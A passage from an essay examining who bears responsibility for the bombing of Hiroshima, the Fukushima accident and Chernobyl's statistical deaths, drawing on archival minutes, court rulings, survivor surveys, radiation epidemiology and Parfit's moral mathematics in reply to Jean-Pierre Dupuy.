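In April 1945 scientists and air force officers formed a committee to choose targets, and in May it met in the office of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. John von Neumann attended. Dupuy later used his conjecture about machines as an example of people planning to lose control, but the people at this meeting were in control of what they planned. According to the minutes of the Target Committee (1945), the physicist Joyce Stearns had looked for targets in large urban areas more than three miles across that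 a blast could damage effectively and that were unlikely to be bombed before August. The committee ranked Kyoto and Hiroshima highest. It considered Kyoto's people "more highly intelligent" and better able to appreciate the weapon. Hiroshima had an army depot and a port, it was small enough for one bomb to destroy much of it, and the nearby hills would probably focus the blast.

The members wanted the first use to be "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. They agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed. They also thought an incendiary raid could follow a day later, since the bomb would probably have paralysed the city's firefighters. At their last meeting, on 28 May, they decided to ignore the war factories, which stood mostly on the edges of the cities, and to aim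 the first bomb at a city centre.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, did not yet know about these recommendations. On 29 May he discussed targets with the army chief of staff, George Marshall. Marshall suggested first attacking a purely military objective, such as a naval base, and after that only factory areas whose inhabitants the Americans had warned to leave. The next morning Stimson sent for General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Groves did not want to show him the committee's report before Marshall had seen it. By Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin." Stimson and Marshall then rejected the committee's three targets, and Kyoto in particular.

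On 31 May Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on the bomb. Over lunch they discussed demonstrating the weapon without killing anyone, but Oppenheimer and Groves thought that only an attack on real buildings would impress the Japanese. In the afternoon, after Marshall had left, Stimson insisted that they could not concentrate on a civilian area. But he accepted the chemist James Conant's suggestion that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. The committee decided to give no warning.

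Malloy thinks that Stimson deceived himself by regarding such a target as mainly military, and that Groves helped him do so. Groves knew that the plan was to hit the middle of the city and apparently never corrected him. The air crews were free to choose the aiming point, and the crew of the *Enola Gay* chose a bridge in the centre of Hiroshima.

On 6 June, Stimson told Truman that he disliked the ordinary bombing of Japanese cities for two reasons. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he was a little afraid that the air force would leave no city intact enough to show what the new weapon could do. Together, these reasons make it hard to believe that he did not know what he was planning.

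Other people saw that there was a choice and questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, collects their memoranda. In June a group of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, asked for a preliminary warning so that the country could keep its position as a "great humanitarian nation". In July the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition, which never reached Truman. Oppenheimer and three colleagues, however, advised using the bomb soon.

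Truman's part is the hardest to establish. In notes he wrote in December 1945 for a speech to journalists, he claimed that at the Potsdam conference in July he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make". The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) prints the passage and comments that he gave himself more responsibility than the documents support. Historians disagree about how much responsibility he deserves. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption he had inherited from Roosevelt. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans.

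In a recent book reviewed in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman did not understand what he was allowing. Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto and exaggerated the difference between it and Hiroshima, and Truman took this for a choice between a city and a military base. He wrote in his journal at Potsdam that the target would be "a purely military one". Historians have often read this as a lie or as self-deception, but Wellerstein thinks Truman believed it. The bombing of Nagasaki also seems to have surprised Truman, because the July directive had told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval.

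Wellerstein's case rests partly on missing evidence. He told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman ever saw the directive, and he describes his conclusions as interpretations. But even if he is right, Truman was the president and could have asked what Hiroshima was, so his ignorance was not like that of a man caught in an earthquake. By 14 August he certainly knew what the bomb did to a city, but he still talked as if the choice were not his. When the Japanese surrender seemed slow in coming that day, he told a British diplomat sadly that he "had no alternative" but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo.

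Two episodes count heavily against the idea that the bombing had no author. Stimson took Kyoto off the target list, and the city of about a million people survived because he objected. Truman stopped the bombing on 10 August with a single order. Both men had the power to intervene, so we can hold them to account for what they let happen as well as for what they prevented. Responsibility was unequal, since Groves knew more than Stimson and Stimson more than Truman, but we can name all three. Dupuy is right that no one sat down and decided whether to bomb Japan, but particular people failed to hold that debate, and several of them had received memoranda asking for one.

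### The Shimoda case

No court has ever tried any of these men. The only judges to rule on the bombings at length sat in Tokyo, in a case against Japan. According to Mizukawa's series *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, five survivors brought the case in 1955, and one of them died before it ended more than eight years later. They sued Japan because it had given up all claims against the United States in the San Francisco Peace Treaty. Four of them asked for 200,000 yen each, about 550 dollars at the time, according to the judgment of the Tokyo District Court (1963).

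The Japanese government defended itself partly by denying that the bombings had clearly broken the law. But on 10 August 1945 Japan had protested to the United States, through Switzerland, that the new bomb violated international law. The government's lawyers now explained that Japan had protested as a country at war, and that the matter might look different from a more objective standpoint.

The court gave its verdict on 7 December 1963, the anniversary of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The presiding judge, Toshimasa Koseki, read out the reasons before the result. Akira Takakuwa, one of the other two judges, later told the Chugoku Shimbun that "it took a lot of nerve" (*Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, unfinished judgment, Part 12*). The judges found both bombings unlawful. They reasoned that international law allowed indiscriminate bombing only of a city that was resisting an approaching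 army, which Hiroshima and Nagasaki were not doing. They added that the bomb caused unnecessary suffering, at least as cruel as that from poison gas, which the law already prohibited.

The plaintiffs still lost. The judges held that international law gave individuals no right to claim damages from a state, and that American law would not have let the survivors sue the United States. The peace treaty had therefore taken away nothing the survivors could have used. The judges also blamed Japan for starting the war on its own authority and driving so many of its people to death, injury and insecurity. They said that helping the survivors was up to parliament and the cabinet, and they deplored the poverty of Japanese politics.

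Neither side appealed. According to the Chugoku Shimbun, the plaintiffs' lawyer valued the judges' call for more relief. Experts consulted at the time concluded that the government could not appeal against the court's reasoning because it had won the case. Okinori Kaya, the justice minister, told parliament with some reservation that he would respect the verdict. Kaya had been finance minister at the time of Pearl Harbor, and the Tokyo war crimes tribunal had sentenced him to life imprisonment.

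The judges in the case readily found that the bombings were a wrong and that the United States had committed it. But they could not make anyone pay for it, and they never heard from the United States, which was not a party. The fact that nobody has answered for Hiroshima therefore does not show that it has no author.

### Whose wrong does the cenotaph mean?

The inscription on the stone chest that holds the names of Hiroshima's dead mentions no culprit. The chest stands under an arch in the Peace Memorial Park, where children who had lost their parents in the bombing unveiled it on 6 August 1952, just over three months after the American occupation ended. The official English version is a wish that the dead may rest in peace, "for we shall not repeat the evil." The Japanese has no "we". Translated word for word, it reads only "please rest peacefully" and "will not repeat the wrong", which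 leaves open who did the wrong and who is promising not to repeat it.

The mayor, Shinzo Hamai, had wanted both a prayer and a vow but could not find a way to combine them. In *The Cenotaph for the A-bomb Victims*, the journalist Yoshifumi Fukushima (1995) tells how an official from the mayor's office visited his old teacher Tadayoshi Saika, a professor of English literature. Saika looked through some English poetry, murmured a first version and finished it the next day. He and his family had survived the bomb, and every day he wrote down the names of the dead he had known and chanted a sutra for them.

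Three months later Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge who had found all the Japanese defendants innocent at the Tokyo tribunal, came to Hiroshima. The inscription made him angry. He took "we" to mean the Japanese, who had not dropped the bomb, and said that the hands of those who had dropped it were still unclean. If the wrong was the war itself, he added, Japan was not responsible for that either, because Western countries had sown the seeds of it when they set out to conquer the East.

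Pal was plainly right about who dropped the bomb. But he was wrong to clear Japan of responsibility for the war, since it had invaded China and attacked Pearl Harbor, whatever the West had done earlier. Japanese nationalists still quote him for that second half of his protest. In 1970 a group that wanted the city to change the inscription complained that it wiped out responsibility for an atrocity, and in 2005 a young right-wing man damaged the word "wrong" on the stone.

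Saika replied to Pal in a letter that the people of Hiroshima were also citizens of the world and spoke for all humanity, and that anyone who stood before the dead and blamed one country was taking too narrow a view. He had already added the "we" when he translated the inscription. When an American professor told him that only the United States was to blame, he replied that "Japan was at fault, too", according to the Chugoku Shimbun's *Who created the inscription on the Cenotaph?*. Mizukawa reports in another article of the series that Hamai hoped everyone who bowed before the monument would accept a share of the responsibility and apologise to the victims. In 1970 Mayor Setsuo Yamada refused to change the wording and said that its subject was all mankind. Since 1983 a sign beside the cenotaph has explained the inscription as a pledge for all people.

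The Korean historian Kwon Heok-Tae (2023) argues in *Rethinking "Peace" of Hiroshima* that the gap exists because it suited Japan to leave the question open, not because of Japanese grammar. Accusing the United States was inconvenient because Japan grew rich under American military protection. Americans would also have answered that they dropped the bomb to end a war Japan had started, which would have raised questions about the invasion of Asia and the colonial rule of Korea. Thousands of the victims were Koreans, and the Japanese anti-nuclear movement largely ignored them when they asked for attention in the 1950s. Kwon adds that money helped to make Hiroshima a city of peace. The government at first treated it like any other bombed city, and it received special rebuilding funds only through a 1949 law that made it a memorial to peace.

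Kwon's explanation of why the official reading lasted is stronger than his explanation of the wording. He offers no evidence that Saika was thinking about the alliance with the United States, and Saika gave other reasons at the time, which fit what his students remembered of him. Kwon also says that Japan never officially protested against the bombings, but it did so within days. His political argument is still persuasive about the decades that followed, when successive mayors could have named those responsible and chose not to.

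The inscription treats the bombing as a wrong that people did, since only people can promise not to repeat a wrong, so it is not an example of the naturalisation of evil. Stones in some Japanese villages carry warnings to later generations not to build below the line a tsunami once reached, but no promise that the sea will stay away. Saika called the bombing of Hiroshima the greatest evil of the twentieth century. The official reading spreads the responsibility too widely. If all humanity is the author, a child who burned to death in Hiroshima bears the same share as General Groves. In 1952 the novelist Yoshie Hotta suggested a better wording, from the point of view of ordinary people: "we shall not allow anyone to repeat the evil."

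### What the survivors felt

We cannot infer what the survivors thought from the city's official language. Anders believed in 1958 that they bore no grudge and never mentioned the culprits. For some years they could hardly have done so in print, because in September 1945 the occupation authorities issued a press code that banned anything likely to cause resentment of the Allies. Within six weeks of the bombing, the prominent politician Ichiro Hatoyama had named an author in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, calling the use of the bomb a breach of international law and a war crime. The authorities closed the newspaper for two days that September, partly because it had quoted him.

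Press censorship had ended by 1949, nine years before Anders arrived, so it cannot fully explain what he heard. People may have learned under censorship to keep their anger to themselves. Yoshifumi Fukushima writes that when Pal criticised the inscription in 1952, many survivors who had been unable to express their bitterness sympathised with him. Kwon also finds anger at the United States in survivors' private journals, though it soon disappeared from public discussion.

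The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied the survivors more carefully than Anders did. In 1962 he interviewed seventy-five of them in Hiroshima. He picked thirty-three at random from a university's lists and chose the other forty-two because they were prominent or articulate about the bomb. *Death in Life* (1967) describes how many of them stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, which Lifton called psychic closing-off, and later felt guilty for surviving when others died. A visitor might well take that numbness for a lack of hatred. But Lifton also found resentment, much of it against the American commission that examined survivors without treating them and made them feel like guinea pigs. Some survivors may also have been more polite than they felt because they were talking to an American.

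More recently, the news agency Kyodo has asked survivors about blame directly. Before President Obama visited Hiroshima in 2016, it asked 115 survivors whether they wanted an apology from the United States. About 78 per cent did not, and about 16 per cent did. In 2025 Kyodo surveyed some 1,500 survivors, and about 46 per cent said they could not forgive the United States for dropping the bombs. Another 24 per cent had no particular feelings about it, and 17 per cent did not know.

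These answers are compatible, because someone can hold a country responsible and still see no point in asking it to apologise. The surveys have limits. Most of the people who answered in 2025 had been children when the bomb fell, and the older survivors whom Anders met were dead. Fewer than a quarter of the questionnaires were returned. But people neither forgive an earthquake nor refuse to forgive one, so nearly half of these survivors still had an author in mind after eighty years. The quarter with no particular feelings come closest to the people Anders described.

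### Fukushima and the warnings before 2011

On 11 March 2011, the earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as they should. About fifty minutes later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment, much of which was in basements. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

The Japanese parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission led by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "clearly manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant. The regulators had let the industry talk them out of stricter rules.

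In *Fukushima*, the French philosopher Alain-Marc Rieu (2016) similarly argues that the earthquake triggered the disaster but that its effective cause was the system of institutions that made it possible. TEPCO's managers chose the reactors, the building standards and the emergency systems, so he holds the network around the company responsible first. Energy companies, he writes, funded much of the media and gave jobs to retired officials. In his view, people knew of the dangers, or at least suspected them, and the trouble began when they chose to ignore them or pretended not to know.

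Several facts support him. When TEPCO built the plant in the 1960s, it cut a bluff of about 35 metres down to 10, partly so that it would not have to pump seawater so high. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts estimated a 20 per cent chance that a large tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast, within thirty years. In 2008 TEPCO used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the defences at the time were designed for less than 6 metres.

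Engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear division. In July 2008 he told them to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method first. The company built no new defences in the meantime. It reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height arrived.

Muto's decision lies between innocence and recklessness. Companies often ask for a second opinion on an alarming number, and some experts did doubt the 2002 assessment. But TEPCO could have sealed the doors of its generator rooms while it waited. In October 2012 the company admitted that it could have prepared better, and that it had worried that new safety measures would alarm local people and encourage lawsuits. That admission is also relevant to Dupuy's bet that the managers of nuclear power are honest, as is TEPCO's confession ten years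 earlier that it had falsified safety records. Several of its top executives resigned over the falsification.

### Why the courts disagreed

Public prosecutors twice decided not to charge anyone. Japanese law lets a panel of ordinary citizens overrule them, and in 2015 one did. Three former executives (Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata) went on trial for professional negligence. They were charged over the deaths of forty-four people, mostly elderly patients from a hospital near the plant, during or after a chaotic evacuation.

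The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. The judges reasoned that the only sure way to prevent the accident would have been to shut the plant down until new defences were ready. They would impose such a drastic duty only with proof that the executives could have foreseen a giant tsunami with some confidence, and they did not think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough for that. The Tokyo High Court agreed in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, making them final.

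A group of shareholders had meanwhile sued the executives for the damage their decisions had done to the company. In July 2022 a different bench of the same district court ordered four of them, including the three on trial, to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen (some $95 billion). No individual could pay that much, and the money would have gone to the company, not directly to the people who had lost their homes. The judges considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action, and thought that making the main buildings watertight, which would have taken about two years, could well have prevented the disaster.

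The two courts looked at much the same evidence and disagreed, largely because they were considering different precautions. A manager needs much better evidence to close a power station than to buy watertight doors. The second court's question was fairer because it asked what a careful company would have done in 2008, without assuming that the only choices were to shut the plant or do nothing. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the second court's award because it did not think the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami, and the shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

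The Supreme Court had already cleared the government in June 2022, in a case brought by evacuees. The majority accepted that the state could have ordered TEPCO to build a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate. But the 2011 earthquake was far stronger than estimated and the wave came from a wider front, so the majority thought the water would probably have flooded the plant despite the wall. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings would have helped. The majority's reasoning makes it harder to find an author for the disaster, because a person who neglects a precaution has not caused a disaster that the precaution would not have stopped.

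### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offers a different reason to doubt that accidents like this have authors. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems produce catastrophes however carefully people run them. Such systems are complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop a failure from spreading.

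Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought they had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Investigators blamed them. Perrow thought this was unfair, because several small failures had combined in a way that made sense only afterwards. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even if rare.

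In 2011 Perrow applied the theory to Fukushima in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Three reactors failed one after another, and the explosion at one made it harder to save the next. This fits his idea of tight coupling and supports Dupuy's claim that we can lose control of our own creations even when everyone means well.

But the accident began when water flooded generators that stood within its reach, not with a mysterious combination of small faults. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a wave could reach that high. The nuclear power station at Onagawa, further up the coast, was closer to the epicentre and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its reactors were just as complex and as tightly coupled, but they shut down safely, mainly because the company that built them had put the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea at the insistence of one of its executives. Onagawa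 was also lucky that one of its power lines survived the earthquake. Still, the builders' decisions explain why one plant flooded and the other stayed dry, which Perrow's theory does not.

Even a perfect example of a normal accident would not be entirely without an author. Perrow concluded that nobody should run a system that is bound to fail eventually with catastrophic results, and he wanted the United States to give up nuclear power. He thought the real issue was the power to impose risks on many people for the benefit of a few. On his view, the operators are innocent, but the people who chose to build the system are not, because they accepted that some accident would happen even if they could not predict which one.

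That answer applies only to people who knew, or should have known, how dangerous the system was. It also proves less than accusers usually want. A government that approves fifty reactors may be responsible for running the risk of a meltdown, but it has not decided that one of them will melt down on a particular afternoon. Its decision also has to be judged against alternatives such as coal, which also kills people.

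### What inquiries and courts can find

A commission of inquiry can investigate any cause of a disaster because it does not have to convict anyone. Kurokawa's commission could therefore describe a whole system of companies and regulators, but it was much weaker on individuals. It found the root causes in organisations and rules rather than in anyone's incompetence. In his foreword to the English version, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The commission had rejected nature as an excuse, but this explanation came close to being another. The American political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

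A criminal court has the opposite limitation, because it can judge only the people in front of it, for particular deaths, and must acquit if the prosecution leaves a reasonable doubt. The acquittals of Muto and Takekuro therefore mean only that the prosecution did not prove these two men guilty of negligence, and they leave open whether the accident was natural or TEPCO had been careful enough. The trial was still of some use to those who wanted an explanation, because the executives had to answer questions in public about what they had done with the estimate of 15.7 metres. A civil court can require less proof and order payment without convicting anyone, but it too needs a defendant it can reach, as the survivors in the Shimoda case discovered.

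In these two cases, legal accountability did not match intent. Three men spent years in court over the Fukushima accident, which none of them wanted. The men who chose the centre of Hiroshima as a target left minutes of their meetings. They never faced trial for that choice, and the Tokyo tribunal tried only the defeated side.

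## Chernobyl's unidentifiable victims and the ethics of very small harms

Nobody can identify most of the people whom Chernobyl may have killed. By contrast, the stone chest in Hiroshima holds the names of the city's dead, and the charges against the three TEPCO executives concerned forty-four particular people. On 26 April 1986 an explosion tore open a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and the burning reactor spread radioactive material over Europe for ten days. A few hundred people received very large doses of radiation, while hundreds of millions received very small ones.

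Dupuy used Chernobyl as the main worked example in his Tokyo lecture. He says that people acting in equally good faith have put the deaths at 40 and at 400,000. The English version prints 40,000 instead of 40, which must be a slip, because he later mentions people who count the deaths in tens. Both versions also date the accident to August 1986 instead of April.

Very low and very high estimates of Chernobyl's toll have both had defenders. In 2001 a representative of the International Atomic Energy Agency told a conference in Kyiv that the accident had caused thirty-one deaths and two thousand easily curable thyroid cancers in children, and that there was no validated evidence that the radiation had affected public health in any other way. Third World Resurgence, a campaigning magazine, cites a calculation of 317,000 to 475,000 deaths worldwide.

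### What the figure of 4,000 covers

The best-known estimate comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight international bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Its September press release, WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), opens with the estimate that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation from the accident. About fifty emergency workers had died of radiation sickness, and nine children of thyroid cancer. The other 3,940 deaths are fatal cancers predicted statistically among 200,000 emergency workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas, just under 600,000 people in all.

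The figure leaves out most of the five million people who lived in contaminated parts of the three countries, and everybody in the rest of Europe. This appears only further down the press release, which also contrasts the 4,000 with earlier "speculations" about tens of thousands of deaths. openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* objected that the opening claim wasn't true. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International nevertheless relied on the 4,000 to call estimates of tens or hundreds of thousands exaggerated, although a figure for part of the exposed population can't show that estimates for the whole are too high.

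Dupuy points out that the Forum predicted these deaths with a model that applies to any dose, however small, and that the same model gives thirty or forty thousand deaths when applied to everyone who received radiation from the accident. He complains that the official estimate omits everyone else who was exposed, and that many readers took the omission to mean that none of them would die. He doesn't mention that the WHO's full health report, published in 2006, added as many as 5,000 deaths among the five million. Few people noticed this second figure, which still left out the rest of Europe.

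### The linear no-threshold model

The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of how much biological harm different kinds of radiation do. According to the linear no-threshold model, the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, and no dose is so small that it carries no risk. To predict the deaths in a population, one multiplies three numbers:

Expected deaths = People × Average dose × Risk per sievert

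The usual estimate of the risk is about 5 per cent per sievert. Suppose that a million people receive 10 millisieverts (0.01 sieverts) each, about as much as four years of natural background radiation. People in the less contaminated areas around Chernobyl received roughly this much, or somewhat more, over twenty years. The model predicts 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 deaths. It predicts the same number if a hundred thousand people receive ten times the dose, because the prediction depends only on the total dose. In 1988 a United Nations scientific committee put the total dose from Chernobyl at about 600,000 person-sieverts. At 5 per cent per sievert, this gives 30,000 deaths, the lower of Dupuy's two figures.

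Nobody could detect the 500 extra deaths. About a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, so we would expect 200,000 cancer deaths among the million without any accident. This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8, which is 400, so an excess of 500 is hardly larger than the ordinary variation. Even a researcher who knew exactly how many deaths to expect would usually be unable to tell the excess from chance. No researcher does know, because cancer rates also depend on smoking, diet and much else.

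However, the 3,940 deaths in the Forum's estimate are hard to detect because of uncertainty about the normal number of cancer deaths, rather than chance. About a quarter of the 600,000 people, or 150,000, would have died of cancer anyway, with a standard deviation of less than 350. An excess of nearly 4,000 would be clear if anyone knew the normal number to within 1 per cent. Nobody did, because the Soviet Union was breaking up, the emergency workers and evacuees had scattered across it, and people's health was changing for other reasons. WHO therefore expected the increase of about 3 per cent to be "difficult to observe", though researchers had already seen more leukaemia among the most heavily exposed workers.

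A perfect study might detect all 3,940 extra deaths, but it could not identify the victims, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Chernobyl would have caused two or three of every hundred cancer deaths in the group, but doctors could not tell which ones.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the risk of cancer rises in a straight line from a dose of zero. Most of the evidence for this comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose added risk was roughly proportional to the dose down to about 100 millisieverts. The model extends the line from there to zero. The French physicist Georges Charpak, whom Dupuy cites, gave a mathematical reason for doing so. Spontaneous damage to cells already causes many cancers, and a little radiation adds slightly to that damage. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so a small addition should raise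 the number of cancers in proportion. This is a good argument for a straight line at low doses if radiation works in the same way as spontaneous damage, but the line could still be much less steep than at Hiroshima, or steeper.

### What the studies of nuclear workers found

Nuclear industry workers wear instruments that record their radiation doses, which are mostly small and spread over many years. The largest study of them, INWORKS, followed nearly 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom about 28,000 died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues). The workers' death rate from these cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a likely range of 27 to 77 per cent. For this radiation, a gray is about the same as a sievert, and few workers received close to that much. For doses below 100 milligrays alone, the estimated risk per gray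 was roughly twice as high but less precise.

Many experts had expected radiation to do less harm when people receive it slowly, because cells then have time to repair the damage. The figure of 5 per cent per sievert already assumes that slow or small doses are half as dangerous as large, sudden ones. But *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (BMJ Group, 2023) reports that the INWORKS researchers found no evidence of a lower risk per unit of dose. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) reports a far steeper increase for leukaemia, of 268 per cent per gray, though leukaemia is a much rarer cause of death.

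Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) found a lower risk among 167,003 British workers in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28 per cent per sievert, with a likely range of 6 to 53 per cent. INWORKS includes British workers, so the two studies overlap. Applied crudely to the million people in the example, the British result gives about 560 deaths and the international one about 1,040, so the model's estimate of 500 is not obviously too high.

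Neither study is decisive. The INWORKS researchers had no individual records of smoking, although leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference to their result. Critics of the model can also cite an official source, Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards*, which maintains that studies have consistently failed to show statistically significant harm below 100 millisieverts when people receive the dose slowly. That claim is hard to reconcile with INWORKS. It also proves less than it seems to, because even a study of a million people could easily miss 500 deaths, as the example shows.

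In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model. The commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, published in July 2026, proposes to keep the model because there is no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no alternative ready for use. It cites a 2020 analysis that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, but it also says that the margin of error at low doses includes no effect. The radiation will therefore probably kill some hundreds of the million people, but it could kill a thousand or more, or nobody.

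### Whether to count the deaths

Radiation experts who accept the model for setting safety rules often object to using it to estimate deaths. Since 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends the rules, has advised against calculating deaths by adding up trivial doses across huge populations. If eight billion people each received one extra microsievert, about as much as they get from nature in four hours, the model would predict 400 deaths. No conceivable study could check this prediction, and multiplying by billions turns a small error in the assumed risk per person into a large one.

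Counting may also do harm. WHO calls the damage to mental health the largest public health problem the accident created. Many residents of the region believed that radiation had shortened their lives, and some gave up looking after themselves. The Forum thought that being described as victims rather than survivors had made them feel helpless. Dupuy is scornful of this account, in which the radiation did very little and people fell ill mostly because they believed otherwise. But it may well be partly true, and it hardly excuses anyone, because people who fell ill from fear or from losing their homes did so as a result of the reactor explosion.

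The danger of frightening people is a reason to explain the numbers properly. A dose of ten millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying from cancer from 20 per cent to about 20.05 per cent. Officials can tell people this and also publish an estimate of the total number of deaths.

Dupuy concludes that no purely scientific assessment of Chernobyl is possible. The dead are "irreparably statistical", so whether to count them is an ethical choice. He is right that the choice is ethical, but how many people the radiation killed is a question of fact, even if nobody ever answers it. He also says he neither defends nor refutes the model, so he can accuse the Forum of inconsistency but cannot assert that tens of thousands died.

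A possible defence of the Forum against the charge of inconsistency is that the emergency workers received around 100 millisieverts on average, a dose at which there is direct evidence of harm, while most Europeans received less than one. This would have been a good reason to limit the estimate to 600,000 people and say that the effect on everyone else was unknown, but it did not justify calling the result a total.

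Regulators routinely count unidentifiable deaths when they decide how much to spend on safety. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the American proposal gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable cost for preventing one person-rem, a hundredth of a person-sievert. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, this comes to about $10 million for each death prevented. Nobody asks whose death it is, just as nobody asks which drivers a crash barrier will save. It would be strange to count such deaths when planning a power station and to treat them as unreal after it has exploded. Still, overestimates of danger that are acceptable in safety planning are not acceptable in a report of what happened.

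### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

Dupuy takes his philosophical argument from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which has a chapter on five mistakes people make when working out the effects of their actions. Dupuy picks out two of them. One is treating a very small chance of a large effect as zero. The other is ignoring effects because nobody can perceive them, even when they fall on a great many people.

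Two years before Chernobyl, Parfit used the example of nuclear engineers to illustrate the mistake of ignoring small chances. Suppose the engineers ignore one-in-a-million chances, and each of a reactor's many components has that chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With enough components and reactors, the world will soon have run this risk a million times, and there will probably have been a catastrophe.

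To illustrate the mistake about imperceptible effects, Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. At first, each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit called these men the harmless torturers and thought they were obviously acting wrongly.

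Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Parfit found the first plausible but hoped the second would persuade readers who deny that imperceptible harms exist.

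Dupuy applies both mistakes to Chernobyl, but only the one about small chances really fits. If the model is right, the radiation slightly raised each person's chance of dying. The harm itself is perceptible, since the 500 victims in the example die of cancer in full view of their families, and only the cause is hidden. Dupuy also compares the problem to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which adding one hair never turns a bald man into one who isn't bald, yet adding enough hairs does. That paradox arises because "bald" has no sharp boundary, whereas dying of cancer has a sharp enough one.

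The torturers also differ from Chernobyl in a way that matters for Dupuy's larger argument about evil without intention. Their victims are easy to name, but it is hard to say how much each torturer contributed, whereas at Chernobyl the harm came from a single reactor and we cannot name the victims. Suppose a man puts enough poison into a city's reservoir to kill one in every two thousand people who drink from it, by a disease that many of them would have caught anyway. No doctor could say whom he had killed, but he would still be a mass murderer. Not knowing Chernobyl's victims therefore does not clear the reactor's designers, its operators or the Soviet officials above them. Unlike the poisoner, they meant no harm, but whether they were negligent doesn't depend on whether anyone can identify the dead. A family seeking compensation would have a harder time, since they would have to show that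 the accident caused a particular cancer.

### Voting and the collective subject

Dupuy compares the deaths from low doses to votes in an election. Unless the votes are almost evenly split, which he suggests has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, every voter has to admit that the result would have been the same without his ballot. Yet the ballots alone decide the result. He thinks we escape this puzzle by imagining a collective subject. When France approved the Maastricht Treaty on European union by a very small majority (in September 1992, not 1991 as both versions of the lecture say), commentators said that the French people in their wisdom had said yes to Europe while warning those who wanted to go too fast. Dupuy admits that this collective subject is, strictly speaking, a fiction. But he argues that if we may talk this way, we may equally say that Chernobyl is responsible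 for tens of thousands of deaths.

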